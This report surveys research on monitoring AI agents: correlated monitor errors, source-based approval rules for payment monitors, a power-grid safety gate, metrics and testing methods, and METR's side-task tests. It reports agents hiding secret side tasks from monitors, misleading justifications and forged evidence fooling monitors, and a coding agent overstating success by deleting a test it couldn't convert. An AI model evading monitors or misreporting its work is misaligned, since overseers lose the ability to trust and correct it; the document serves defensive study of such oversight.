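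Kohli deliberately chose many sentences on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are debatable. But the panel was worth only about 2.7 votes even on the easiest sentences, and 2.0 on a separate test with clear answers.

A correlation of that size would still leave a second monitor useful. If two monitors each miss 10% of an agent's failures, and their misses correlate at 0.39, about 4.5% of failures will get past both. That is more than four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent, but less than half of what one monitor misses alone. Monitors built on a single base model can also complement one another. In *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*, twelve monitors all used GPT-4.1-mini but had different prompts or extra training. The best group of three gained 2.4 times as much detection as a baseline that used the same amount of compute.

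### Why three votes from one document count as one

In all of these tests, the models read the same material, and nobody had falsified it. If the material is false, different models can be wrong at the same time even if their ordinary mistakes are unrelated.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes finding the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. Suppose five AI reviewers check a change to a company's servers, any three can approve it, and three of them rely on the same traffic data. If that data is stale, all three may approve a harmful change, so the number is one. Adding more reviewers while still requiring three approvals can't raise the number, because the three who share the data are still enough to approve the change. The number reflects only the shared causes that engineers know about, and discovering another may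 lower it but can't raise it.

The number of votes can't even distinguish some frauds from correct payments. Suppose that an AI agent proposes payments to suppliers, and nine monitors must check each one before the money moves. Models A, B and C each run three times, once with the invoice, once with the company's accounting record and once with the supplier's website. One day, someone forges an invoice to redirect a payment, and every invoice reader approves the fraud. On another day, a misleading note accompanies a correct payment. All nine monitors read the note, and it persuades models A and B to refuse. The nine monitors behave as follows:

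| | Reads the invoice | Reads the accounting record | Reads the website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Approves only the fraud | Refuses both | Refuses both |
| Model B | Approves only the fraud | Refuses both | Refuses both |
| Model C | Approves both | Approves only the correct payment | Approves only the correct payment |

A fraudulent payment and a correct one each get three approvals. Requiring three approvals lets both payments through, and requiring four stops both. But the approvals for the fraudulent payment are all based on the invoice, while those for the correct payment are based on three different sources. A rule that requires approvals based on at least two different sources stops the fraud and lets the correct payment through.

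Giving some monitors more weight doesn't fix vote counting if any of the three sources might be forged and a note might persuade any two models. If the weights add up to 1, at least one source's readers have a combined weight of at least one third. The threshold must therefore be above one third to stop a fraud when that source is forged. But at least one model's three monitors have a combined weight of at most one third, so the rule blocks a correct payment if only that model approves it.

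In distributed computing, a "fail-prone set" is a group of components that may all fail at once. To design a voting rule, researchers list these sets instead of assuming that any two or three components might fail. Zanolini applies the idea to AI monitors and makes two lists, one for each kind of error. The first contains the groups that an attack can fool into approving a bad payment, which in the example are the three columns of the table. The second contains the groups that an attack can fool into refusing a correct payment, which in the example are the pairs of rows.

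A rule can stop every bad payment and allow every correct one only if no group from the first list combines with a group from the second to include all the monitors. The example meets this condition because a column and two rows always leave out two monitors. If two such groups did include every monitor, and the second group did not approve a correct payment, the monitors still approving it would all belong to the first group, which can be fooled into approving a fraud. A fraud could then receive the same approvals as the correct payment, and no rule could tell them apart.

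### Zanolini's payment monitors

Zanolini tested how well real monitors fit this picture, using fictional payments and suppliers. The test paired each of four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with each of three sources (an invoice email, the company's vendor record and the supplier's web portal), making twelve monitors. Each monitor checked every payment against its one source, and also read the user's request, the proposed payment and the agent's written justification for it. These were blocking monitors, because a payment went ahead only if enough of them approved it.

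Zanolini pre-registered two rounds of tests, fixing the hypotheses and pass criteria before any model received a question. In the pilot, the twelve monitors judged 2,200 payments. An attack counted as fooling a monitor if the monitor was wrong on at least half of the payments the attack affected. Zanolini put all the groups of fooled monitors into a single list. Two of these groups together included all twelve monitors, so under the standard theory no rule could work. Under the pre-registered criteria, the planned larger study therefore did not go ahead.

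Zanolini found, however, that the groups differed by type of error. In groups that wrongly approved a fraud, all the monitors had read the same source. Groups that wrongly refused a payment had 8 to 10 monitors and spanned all three sources. Both groups that had ended the study were of this second kind, which can block correct payments but can't let a fraud through. Zanolini noticed this only after seeing the data, so ran a second pre-registered study with 6,560 new test cases.

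The same pattern appeared in 99.9% of the fraud cases, where the monitors that wrongly approved all read the same source. This is partly a result of the design, because a forged invoice reaches only the monitors that read invoices. A more informative result is that the agent's misleading justifications, which every monitor read, almost never persuaded a monitor to approve a fraud. Even during development, the most successful justification made its target monitor approve only 8.3% of frauds.

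Misleading justifications made many monitors refuse correct payments, and which monitors refused depended mainly on how easily each model could be persuaded. All 38 misleading texts aimed at one or two models made Ministral refuse at least half of the correct payments, whichever model the text targeted. Seventeen of the texts had the same effect on Qwen, 9 on Llama and none on Gemma, the smallest of the four. When Zanolini hid the justification from a copy of the monitors, wrong refusals fell to within five percentage points of the normal error rate. Anthropic's offline monitor similarly did better on one incident when it couldn't read the agent's reasoning.

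Sharing a base model mattered much less than the earlier studies of correlated errors might suggest. Across pairs of monitors, failing together under attack had a rank correlation of 0.70 with sharing a source and 0.01 with sharing a model. Pairs' shared errors on ordinary payments didn't predict their joint failures under attack either. So a company can't choose monitors that will withstand an attack just by checking how often they disagree on ordinary cases.

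### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini then compared voting rules with the rule that approvals must come from readers of at least two sources. The voting rules had thresholds and weights chosen on half of the attacks, and the comparison used the other half. At equal safety, with each rule allowing about 0.1% of frauds, the results were:

| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
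| Vote weighted by each monitor's past accuracy | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of the 12 monitors approve | 33.2% |
| Majority of the 12 monitors | 57.1% |

The test set contained many attacks designed to block correct payments, so a company would see far fewer blocked payments in ordinary use. The advantage also shrank, to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points, when the voting rules were tested on attacks against a model whose attacks had not been used to choose their weights. In three of the four tests, it was below the 5 points that Zanolini had set in advance as large enough to matter.

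The two-source rule can fail if even one stray error coincides with a forged source. In the test, requiring an extra approval from outside the forged source stopped the remaining frauds but blocked 13.2% of correct payments.

The worst-case test failed, which Zanolini reports as a negative result under the pre-registered terms. One misleading justification, written to influence Gemma, made ten of the twelve monitors refuse correct payments. The other two, a Qwen monitor and a Gemma monitor, read the invoice. Since a forged invoice could make these two approve a fraud, no rule based on these twelve monitors could handle both attacks.

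Zanolini had also pre-registered a version with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, which is an ordinary program that compares the payment's details with the vendor record. Persuasive text has no effect on it, so it continued to approve correct payments under the same attack, and the approvals again came from two sources. Adding the rule engine made it possible for a rule to handle every measured attack. The two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

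A rule engine can still be wrong if someone forges the record it reads. Zanolini calculates that if an attacker forged one record and also persuaded every language model to refuse, a company would need three rule engines on three independent records to keep correct payments moving. If all three records were simple tables of account numbers and amounts, rule engines could do the whole job without AI. Language models are useful because invoices are often emails and many checks require judgement.

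### Larger models

In separate runs, Zanolini gave 340 of the pilot's test cases to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model again read the three sources in turn. These runs were not pre-registered, and the attacks had been developed against the small models.

Forged evidence fooled the large models as reliably as the small ones, but only where they read the forged source. A better model can't tell that an account number is wrong if its only document gives the same number. The effect of misleading text varied widely between models. Misleading justifications made DeepSeek refuse 45% of the correct payments they targeted, while Argon was misled once and Opus and Astra ignored them all.

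Zanolini also tried attacks written for Opus. The stronger attempt changed none of 640 verdicts. A weaker one led Opus to refuse 11 correct payments because it took something in the invoice email as a sign of tampering. In a follow-up test, Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the email contained something similar, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. This caution is reasonable in a monitor, but a company that required the reader of every source to approve each payment would have to investigate many correct ones.

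When all the monitors ran on Opus and Astra, the two-source rule and a rule of two approvals out of three worked equally well. The two-source rule mainly helps when misleading text can sway some of the monitors but not others.

### When monitors can only raise alarms

For an observe-only monitor, wrongly approving a payment corresponds to missing a failure, and wrongly refusing one corresponds to raising a false alarm. The finding about shared evidence also applies directly to these monitors. For the server agent with the stale inventory, one monitor that reads live traffic is likely to add more than several monitors that read the inventory.

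Because a false alarm doesn't stop the agent, a company can use a more sensitive rule, such as paging the engineer whenever all the monitors that use any one source flag an action. This would catch the fraud in the payment example even if someone had forged two of the three sources, which would defeat the two-source rule. But one faulty source is enough to cause a false alarm, and misleading text that causes many false alarms can still overwhelm the reviewers.

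Zanolini's rules treat a monitor that gives no answer as one that has not approved. An observe-only monitor's silence gives no such protection, so each monitor should report that it has checked an action. The alarm should also show which source each verdict relies on, so that an engineer who receives three alarms can see whether they all come from one faulty traffic counter.

The hardest part may be finding independent sources. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, count how many organisations someone would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. If a country's sanctions list copies an entry from the United Nations, the two lists count as one source. Among 70,966 sanctioned people and organisations, about three-quarters of the entries rested on a single source and only about 15% on three or more. For 450 software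 packages, two records that seemed to confirm each package's origin both came from GitHub, and no package had three independent sources. These figures probably overstate the number of independent sources, because some of the remaining sources may share origins that the researchers couldn't identify.

Some questions can be answered from only one source. For example, only the engineer's request shows what the engineer wanted the server agent to do, so every monitor that judges whether the agent did so must rely on that request. Zanolini tested only payments, whose details can be checked against separate records, and does not claim that the results extend to questions with a single source.

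### A power grid with one set of measurements

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) studied the same problem in a simulated local power grid with 26 solar installations. An AI agent proposes to let some of them export more electricity, which raises the voltage nearby. A safety gate (a blocking monitor) uses a computer model of the grid to predict whether the voltage will stay within 5% of its normal level. The agent and the gate rely on the same estimate of the grid's current state, which is based partly on data the solar installations report. If that data is false, the agent and the gate can agree on an unsafe action.

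Xia tested 1,654 requests, all close to the voltage limit. The simulation kept a separate record of the grid's true state, which showed whether each request was safe. When the solar data was false, the ordinary gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though it also ran a standard test for bad data. With accurate data, it would have rejected 99% of the same requests.

Xia's improved gate adds two checks. It first reads four smart meters at customers' premises where the computer model predicts the largest rise in voltage. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and rejects the request if any total is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.05 times the normal voltage and the predicted rise is 0.02. A false estimate of 1.025 gives a total of 1.045, which is within the limit, but a meter reading of 1.035 gives 1.055, so the gate rejects the request.

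The other check is a small physical test, or probe. The gate allows a half or a quarter of the requested change, measures the voltage rise, and compares it with the prediction. The probe is meant to catch errors in the computer model, such as a solar installation recorded on the wrong one of the grid's three electrical phases.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase recorded | Safe requests rejected |
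|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with bad-data test | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Predicted rise added to meter readings | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Probe alone | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Meter readings with predicted rise, then probe | 3% | 12% | 22% |

The meters helped most when the gate recalculated the voltage from their readings. Only checking the readings against the estimate was less effective. Mixing them into the estimate was also less effective, because the false data outweighed them. When the two uses were set to reject a similar share of safe requests, the gate approved 32% of unsafe requests with the readings mixed in and 8% with the readings used directly. Requesting the solar installations' data again helped little because they returned the same false values.

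The probe did almost nothing against false solar data, even though the meters were independent of that data, because the false data barely changed the predicted rise. The probe helped with the wrong phase records, but many unsafe requests still got through because the gate used the same records to work out which phase each meter was on.

The improved gate's low error rate also depended on attackers not adapting to it. Xia found that false solar data could distort the predicted rise as well as the estimate, and attacks that exploited this got 87% of unsafe requests past the gate. When the gate instead calculated the rise from the operator's own settings, attacks designed for it succeeded with 20% of unsafe requests, compared with 78% for a gate that mixed the readings into its estimate.

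Xia also let three Claude models propose the actions and gave them access to the meters. Without a gate, they usually read the meters on their own, and none of the 174 unsafe requests with false solar data led to a voltage violation. But when a note in the data said that verification was unnecessary, two of the models approved three unsafe requests between them. Wrong phase records led to another five violations. The improved gate prevented seven of these eight. The models were also cautious, allowing only 68% to 76% of the safe extra export, while a simple program that trusted the estimate allowed 96% with the same gate in place. These results come from one simulated grid and one family of models.

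An observe-only monitor could read the four meters and do the same calculation, but it couldn't run the probe, because allowing part of a request changes the grid. But if the operator already increases exports in stages, the monitor could compare the rise after the first stage with the prediction and raise an alarm. The operator would need to leave enough time between stages for someone to respond, and on-demand meter readings alone take minutes.

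## How monitors are tested and measured

Xia could count every unsafe request that got past the power grid's safety gate, because the simulation recorded the grid's true state. A company that tests a monitor on real work rarely has such a record, so it has to find or create failures, decide what counts as one, and measure how the monitor handles them. Many techniques for monitoring AI are new, and UK AISI considers their effectiveness and limits poorly understood.

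### What to measure

Besides coverage and detection delay (called detection time in the earlier examples), testers measure a monitor's false-alarm rate and precision. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that point to a real failure.

Coverage can overstate a monitor's usefulness if testers ignore delay. In the earlier example of a script that reaches the production server after ten minutes, the engineer's decision and the shutdown take nine, so the alarm has to come within one minute of the bad command. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm for 90 of 100 test failures, but for only 60 of them within a minute. Its coverage is 90%, but it gives the engineer enough time in only 60% of cases. The average delay would not show this, partly because the ten failures without an alarm have no delay. Reporting coverage within the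 deadline is more useful.

All four measures treat one failure as being as bad as another. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, object that a car which overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement is in less danger than one which overlooks a pedestrian on the road. A detector can also be partly right, as when it finds three of the five people in an image. They propose three measures of what the monitor does for the whole system. Let *S* be the total safety score that a system earns over the rest of a run, and *M* the total score for progress with its task. Averaged over all the situations the system may meet:

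safety gain = *S*(system with monitor) − *S*(system alone)

residual hazard = *S*(perfect system) − *S*(system with monitor)

availability cost = *M*(system alone) − *M*(system with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. The safety gain is negative if the monitor does more harm than good, as the bus monitor did during the stalls of Flight 903.

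Nobody can compute every possible future of a car or an aircraft, so testers estimate the scores from labelled examples. For an image classifier, the simplest method gives a safety score of 0 when the classifier is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, and 1 otherwise. A needless alarm reduces availability. Together, the three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested had a safety gain of about 0.10, a residual hazard of about 0.10, and an availability cost of about 0.3. This scoring assumes that a rejected image does no harm, which is true only if the aircraft has another way to find the runway.

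An observe-only monitor can raise an alarm but cannot intervene, so it improves safety only if somebody responds in time. To measure that improvement, testers have to include the human response by paging real engineers, including at inconvenient hours. A test of the monitor alone can measure only coverage, false alarms and delay.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents issue a million commands a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful commands and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. If an engineer takes 8 minutes to review each alarm, the company needs 17 engineers working 8 hours a day to review them all.

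The general formula is:

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*a*)

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of commands that are harmful), *c* is the coverage and *a* is the false-alarm rate. When harm is this rare, precision depends mostly on *a*. Perfect coverage would add one real alarm a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would remove 900 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about 9 harmless commands in a million. A single summary score can hide this problem. This monitor would score about 0.90 out of 1 on the metric in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which multiplies coverage by the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm.

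Judging whole sessions instead of single commands can reduce false alarms. If the million commands belong to 10,000 sessions and the ten harmful ones are in ten different sessions, a monitor with the same error rates per session would raise 9 real alarms and 10 false ones. But alarms would come later, and long sessions are often harder to judge.

The base rate also depends on what the company counts as a failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), written for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. In one case of overstated success, an agent reported that it had converted a group of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. At a base rate of 2%, a monitor with 90% coverage and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would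 raise about 18 real alarms and 1 false one per 1,000 sessions. Deliberate sabotage is presumably much rarer than overstated success, so a company can't expect the same precision from a monitor that looks for sabotage.

### Ways to test a monitor

In fault injection, testers introduce a possible cause of failure and observe what happens. For example, they could put a stale entry in the inventory, let the server agent work from it in a test environment, and check whether the monitor raises an alarm before the agent removes the wrong firewall rules. The method tests the whole chain from fault to failure, but many injected faults lead to no failure.

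In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) adapted an established fault-injection method to learned systems. They made 79 test sets covering five kinds of problem: new classes of object, noise, shifts such as a change in brightness, adversarial changes, and severe sensor failures that produce, for example, a black image. They kept these images out of the data used to build the monitors.

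One study scored each alarm twice, once for whether the image was unfamiliar and once for whether the alarm prevented a wrong answer. The three monitors it tested were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random. Monitors have changed since 2021, but the comparison with random alarms is still a useful check, and the runway monitors only just passed it.

Testers can also seed a failure directly, without first introducing a fault. They might copy a harmless transcript and insert a command that deletes a production firewall rule, or instruct an agent to do something harmful in a sandbox. They then know which cases are failures. The synthetic attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic use to test their monitors are seeded failures.

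Replay tests a monitor by feeding it recorded signals from past runs. It suits observe-only monitors particularly well because they couldn't have changed the run, so a complete recording contains exactly what they would have received live. If a blocking monitor had stopped a command, the agent would then have done something that isn't in the recording. Replay also lets a company compare several monitors on the same work. It doesn't reproduce live delays or lost events unless the testers add them.

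In shadow operation, a new monitor receives live signals but sends its alarms only to its developers. They learn how many alarms it raises on real work, and how quickly it raises them, before anyone depends on it. Missed failures are much harder to find this way. In the example of a million commands, about 999,000 raise no alarm and one of those is harmful. An engineer who read 1,000 of them at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Reading the commands that scored just below the alarm threshold would improve the odds, unless the monitor had given the harmful command a much lower score.

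Comparing what two monitors catch gives a rough estimate of how many harmful commands both missed. Suppose one catches 9 harmful commands, the other catches 8, and 6 of these are the same. If each monitor's misses are independent of the other's, there were about 9 × 8 / 6 = 12 harmful commands in all. The monitors caught 11 between them, so about one got past both. If the same commands are easy for both monitors to detect, their catches will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. This makes the estimate least reliable for monitors that share a model or evidence.

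### How many failures a test needs

If a monitor misses a share *m* of failures, the probability that it catches all of *n* independent failures is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 failures, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A monitor that missed 1% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of catching all 300. So if a monitor does catch them all, its developers can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of failures.

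If the monitor misses one failure, the developers need 473 cases to support the same claim. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 cases without a miss. Testing the false-alarm rate requires similar numbers of harmless cases, but these are easy to collect.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose the testers write ten attacks and make 30 versions of each by changing file names and wording. A monitor that detects one version of an attack will probably detect all 30, so the test is closer to one with ten cases than one with 300. Detecting all ten attacks is consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

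At ten harmful commands a day, a month of real work would produce 300, but someone would have to identify them without relying on the monitor being tested. Most companies have far fewer known failures, so they have to deliberately insert, or "seed", failures for the test. The results apply to real failures only to the extent that the seeded ones resemble them.

### Why seeded failures may differ from real ones

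Testers can include only the failures they think of. They may write attacks in which an agent hides a harmful purpose, but a real agent may do harm openly because it misunderstands its situation, as Claude Mythos 5 did. A test set containing only covert sabotage would not have revealed that Anthropic's offline monitor accepted the model's mistaken account.

An agent that acts on a tester's instructions may also behave differently from one that fails without being told to. It may refuse, do the harmful part clumsily, or mention its instructions in its output. The last two make the harmful behavior easier for the monitor to detect.

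Making a test more realistic tends to make it harder to label with certainty whether the agent misbehaved. Apollo Research, which tests AI models and develops monitors for them, favours tasks where testers can be certain whether the misbehaviour occurred. For example, testers can give an agent a main task and a secret side task, then check whether it completed the side task.

*Misalignment classifiers* explains why the method doesn't extend easily to monitors that try to judge an agent's intentions. If an attacker makes a side task harder to notice, the agent still either completes it or doesn't. But if the attacker removes the scheming from the agent's written reasoning to fool a monitor for intentional misalignment, people may not be able to confidently call the remaining transcript misaligned either. The best available labels are human judgements, and they are least clear in the cases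 where the monitor fails. This is a good reason to define failures by what the agent did wherever possible, though that definition leaves out plans the agent hasn't yet carried out.

Some developers use another monitor's verdicts as labels. Anthropic's "self-assessment" adds an instruction at the end of each response that makes Claude judge whether the conversation is harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, the technique flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

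These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which may have missed some harmful conversations. If the classifier flagged 80% of them, for example, self-assessment would have caught 78% of that 80%, or about 62% of the total, plus any that only self-assessment flagged. A comparison of this kind would normally count those extra catches as false alarms. They evidently occur, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. Self-assessment is a useful extra layer, but it isn't a separate monitor, because the same model holds the conversation and judges it.

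A company can rely less on any one source of test cases by also testing on real incidents it learned of in other ways, such as from customer complaints or server logs. It should report these results separately, since 20 real incidents would barely affect an average that includes 300 seeded ones.

### A better driver and a less safe car

Simulators can easily produce failures, and testers can run the same scenario with and without a monitor. Ferreira and colleagues recommend such tests because they show both when a monitor prevented a dangerous outcome and when it intervened unnecessarily. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) used such a test to examine whether a monitor remains as effective when the system it monitors improves.

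The simulated car's controller was a neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. The monitor used no machine learning. It read a lidar that the controller didn't use, tracked objects over two consecutive measurements, and estimated their speed relative to the car. If the car came too close to something to stop in time, the monitor triggered emergency braking. Because this monitor intervened instead of only observing, its coverage here is the share of crashes it prevented.

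Terrosi and colleagues saved the controller at five stages of its training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios. The scenarios combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The normal level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each trip ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

Simply repeating a trip with the monitor switched on would have been misleading. A false alarm early in the trip might slow the car, so that it never met the hazard that had caused the crash. Terrosi and colleagues used paired replay instead:

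1. They ran the controller without the monitor and recorded the starting conditions and every action.
2. They replayed the same actions with the monitor running. It could raise alarms but not brake, and they counted these alarms as false.
3. If the original trip had ended in a crash, they let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before it. They chose two seconds to allow for reaction time and braking at the car's top speed of 50 km/h.
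4. If the car avoided the crash, they counted a successful intervention.

The controller improved a great deal, though not steadily. In normal traffic without the monitor, the first version crashed 0.95 times per kilometre and the fifth crashed 0.29 times. The monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57% between those versions. The table compares the fifth version with the second, which was the next best.

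| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 | Version 5 | Coverage, version 2 | Version 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

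Version 5 was safer than version 2 at every level of traffic when each drove without the monitor, but adding the monitor reversed the order. With twice as many vehicles, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor and 18% more often with it. The monitor still helped every version, but it was well matched to the mistakes that version 2 made.

For example, suppose an old version of the server agent makes 80 simple mistakes and 20 subtle ones in a million commands. The monitor catches 95% of the simple ones and 20% of the subtle ones, so it catches 80 of the 100 and misses 20. Retraining reduces the simple mistakes to 10 but raises the subtle ones to 25. The new agent makes only 35 mistakes, but the monitor catches about 14 of them and misses about 21. The monitor's coverage has fallen from 80% to about 41%, although nobody has changed it.

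Coverage falls when training removes mainly the mistakes that the monitor catches. This alone does no harm, because the number of mistakes the monitor misses stays the same. The system becomes less safe only if training also adds mistakes that the monitor misses.

The fall in coverage is far too large to be chance. Each version had at most 600 crashes at each traffic level, which gives a sampling error of around two percentage points. The evidence that the car became less safe is weaker, since the differences range from 4% to 18% and come from a single training run, but they are in the same direction at all four traffic levels.

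The monitor raised false alarms in between 0.4% and 1% of time steps. The simulation had ten steps a second, so a rate of 0.7% means about four steps with a false alarm in every minute of driving. Some of these alarms may have been early warnings, because the method counted any alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Their cars crashed far more often than would be acceptable in a real product, and their method excluded crashes caused by the monitor, such as those from hard braking in traffic. The result still rules out a common shortcut in safety arguments.

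### Why coverage needs measuring again

Suppose a company wants fewer than one missed failure in a million commands. Testing the agent and its monitor together would take about 3 million commands with no missed failure. Testing them separately seems to require far fewer tests. If the agent ran about 30,000 commands without a failure, that would support a failure rate below one in 10,000. If the monitor caught all of 300 seeded failures, that would support a miss rate below 1%, and multiplying the two limits gives one in a million.

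The multiplication is valid if the miss rate describes the failures that this version of the agent makes. Using a rate from an earlier version can give a badly wrong answer. Version 5 with the monitor crashed an average of 0.174 times per kilometre across the four traffic levels. Combining version 5's own crash rate with the coverage measured on version 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

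Coverage therefore depends on the monitor and the controller together. The monitor in the driving test was about as separate and diverse as a monitor can be, with its own sensor and no learned parts, yet its coverage still depended on the controller. Guerin and colleagues likewise warn that their measures hold only for one model in one setting.

After each retraining, the company must remeasure coverage on the new agent's failures. If it waits for natural failures, it needs about 3 million commands to collect 300, and the saving disappears. Seeding is the only alternative that preserves the saving, and the seeds should come from the new version. For example, testers can give the new agent the same difficult tasks and faulty inventories they gave the old one and collect the mistakes it makes.

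A company with two monitors should directly count the failures that both miss. It should repeat the count each time it retrains the agent, because a change in the agent can change how much the monitors' misses overlap, even if the monitors stay the same.

### METR's tests of monitors for AI agents

In January 2026 METR published early results from a test called SHUSHCAST, which measures monitors and agents against each other. An agent receives a main task and a secret side task, and has to complete both without alerting the monitor. The monitor receives the main task and the agent's transcript, but not the side task, and estimates the probability that the agent was doing something other than the main task.

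METR used six main tasks, which would take a person from about two minutes to several hours. They included looking up the number of votes in an election and persuading a small language model to reveal a secret. The nine side tasks were shorter and included copying a phrase into a file and installing a software package with a known security hole. For each pair of agent and monitor, METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent had only a main task, would raise an alarm.

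The main result for each pair was the share of runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor raised no alarm. This share can be low because the monitor is good, or because the agent refused or failed the side task, so METR also reported results for successful side tasks alone.

In METR's tests, more capable monitors caught agents more often, while more capable agents were better at avoiding detection. METR measured capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. When monitors couldn't read the agent's reasoning, an agent was more likely to succeed unnoticed the longer its time horizon was relative to the monitor's. This suggests that companies risk missing misbehavior when they monitor a strong agent with a cheaper, weaker model.

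The monitors caught GPT-5 in an average of 52% of successful side tasks when its reasoning was hidden and 80% when it was visible. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72% and 78%. The gain may have been smaller for Claude because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because the monitors already caught it often without them. METR could use only some of its tasks when reasoning was visible, so a difference in tasks may also have contributed.

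These are corrected figures from July 2026. METR first reported 39% and 92% for GPT-5, then 30% and 88%. The correction reduced the estimated benefit of reading GPT-5's reasoning from more than 50 percentage points to 28, which is still substantial.

The transcripts explain some of the misses. In one run, the agent o3-pro had to get a secret from the small model and also copy a nonsense phrase into a file. It tried the phrase as a password, then recorded it in the file as a candidate password, and every monitor gave this a low suspicion score. Such clever disguises were rare. Agents more often acted suspiciously, and several older models openly mentioned the hidden task.

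Monitors also detected odd behaviour but treated it as harmless. GPT-4o reported that an agent had run a tool for finding security holes, but treated this as part of the search for the secret. In another run, an agent wrote the required phrase into its notes, searched the file for it, and then wrote it again. METR thinks a person would have found this suspicious, but GPT-5 gave it a score of 0.03, below that pair's threshold of 0.12.

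The results are better evidence of these patterns than of exact rates. There were only about 120 innocent runs, so a 5% threshold depends on just six of them, and METR's widest 95% confidence intervals spanned about 50 percentage points. METR assigned a score of 0 when a transcript was too long for the monitor, which affected 23% of the runs that GPT-3.5 Turbo monitored. An operator should count such cases as missing verdicts, not as harmless runs, because the monitor never assessed them. Newer models have since replaced all the agents and monitors in the test, and METR had not trained or prompted the agents to be good at hiding.

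Some of the side tasks also left almost nothing for a monitor to find. An agent could solve a short puzzle entirely in its reasoning and write down one number. METR plans to test this ability separately from harmful actions that a perfect monitor could always detect. The distinction is also useful to companies, because improving a monitor that reads only actions won't help it detect something that left no trace in them.

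### Who should do the testing

A developer's own staff can test monitors on live traffic every day and repeat the tests whenever a model changes. But they also have reasons, some unconscious, to choose failures that the monitor will catch. GovAI's study of offline monitoring found that companies publish too little for outsiders to judge how well such monitoring works.

OpenAI has released some of its monitorability tests and code, and says it will report results in the system cards for its new reasoning models. Publishing tests helps somewhat, because other researchers can repeat them and look for mistakes. But a public test can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal work, or whether anyone reads their alarms.

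Outsiders who depend on a developer for access have to accept its conditions. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's models to monitor the transcripts in which GPT-5's reasoning was visible. So METR could not find out whether another company's model, being more independent, would have read that reasoning more critically.

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of the main AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Apollo proposes that these "embedded" evaluators try to verify or refute each of a developer's safety claims. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Such tests also provide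 little information about the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every deployment.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply this approach to monitors. Hobbhahn is Apollo's chief executive. They leave out sandboxes and blocking and concentrate on whether anyone would notice an agent that subverted its monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident properly. The proposal therefore fits observe-only monitors well. It contains six claims for evaluators to test, three of which are:

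- Coverage: the company has monitors in every setting in which it uses its models internally.
- Capability: the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs inside the company outside its control.
- Trust: the company can trust the monitors themselves.

"Coverage" here means the share of the work that the monitors watch, not the share of failures they catch. To check it, evaluators need a list of everything that runs a model, from a source other than the monitoring system. Records of computing use would work, since a rogue deployment could avoid the monitors but would still need processors. Evaluators could use this method to check, for example, OpenAI's reported figure of less than 0.1% unmonitored traffic.

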